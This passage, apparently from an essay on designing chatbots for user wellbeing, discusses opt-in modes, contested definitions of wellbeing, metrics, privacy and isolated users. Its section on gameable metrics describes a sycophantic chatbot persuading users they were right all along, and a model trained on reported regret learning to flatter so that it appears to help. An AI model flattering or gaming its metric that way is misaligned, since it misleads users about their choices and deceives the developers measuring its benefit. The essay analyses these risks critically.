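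The people who opt in may also be those who need the mode least, which is a good reason to run the follow-up survey on the default model too, and not to rely on an optional mode in place of a safe default.

People disagree about what wellbeing is. Someone who leaves a controlling partner or a strict religious community may be lonelier and less satisfied for months, and still be right to leave. A chatbot trained to keep social connection above a set level might nudge that person to stay. Even the published codes disagree about ordinary kindness. OpenAI's example answer to a user who mentions feeling lonely includes "I'm here if you'd like to talk", which could well fail Huang's check against a chatbot presenting itself as a source of comfort.

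OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025 to help define healthy interactions, but a panel can't decide what is healthy for a billion people. However, a company doesn't need a full theory of wellbeing to avoid making people ill. It could block a release if it causes any of a few widely accepted harms, such as worse depression or lost sleep, and let each user choose the goals that a coaching chatbot works towards.

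**Metrics that developers or models can game.** Regret is a risky target because a chatbot can reduce it by persuading people that they were right all along. Cheng's sycophantic chatbot did roughly that in a single conversation. A model trained to reduce reported regret might learn to do the same and appear to be helping. Measures such as hours slept or a friend's account would be harder to game because the chatbot has less chance to influence them by persuasion. Using the survey only to choose between two or three finished models also gives a model far less opportunity to exploit the survey's flaws than training on it would.

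Following people for weeks also raises privacy concerns because it means collecting sensitive facts about them. Studying a small sample of people who consent limits the intrusion, and companies already record when each user returns.

Losing users to a more flattering rival would be a real drawback, and such rivals are easy to find. In Huang's test, the openly downloadable DeepSeek and Qwen models failed about 60% of checks, with no clear improvement between releases. An optional mode limits the loss because people who dislike it can stay with the same company's default. Rules that bind every large provider, as Shi and colleagues propose, would limit it further, though they would be hard to enforce on models that people run on their own computers. Figures on how many users xAI gained or lost as Grok's behaviour changed would be better evidence than predictions, but nobody has published any.

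To avoid the cost, a company might leave the training alone and add role buttons and reminders. Anderson and colleagues expect that the underlying model would still favour responses that win users' approval. Kirk's tests give this view some support, because users could override written instructions about a model's manner through conversation much more easily than they could override a change made inside the model.

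A prompt to call a friend is useless to a housebound man whose friends have died, and may remind him of their deaths. Wang and colleagues accept that badly timed attempts to reconnect someone with other people can disrupt support, and would let users adjust the limits on reliance on the chatbot. A sensible design would drop the prompt, continue the conversation, and perhaps help him find a telephone befriending service. The follow-up survey should report results for isolated people separately. A version that gets most users back in touch with their friends could leave isolated users with less support than before, and if there are few of them, the average would still improve.
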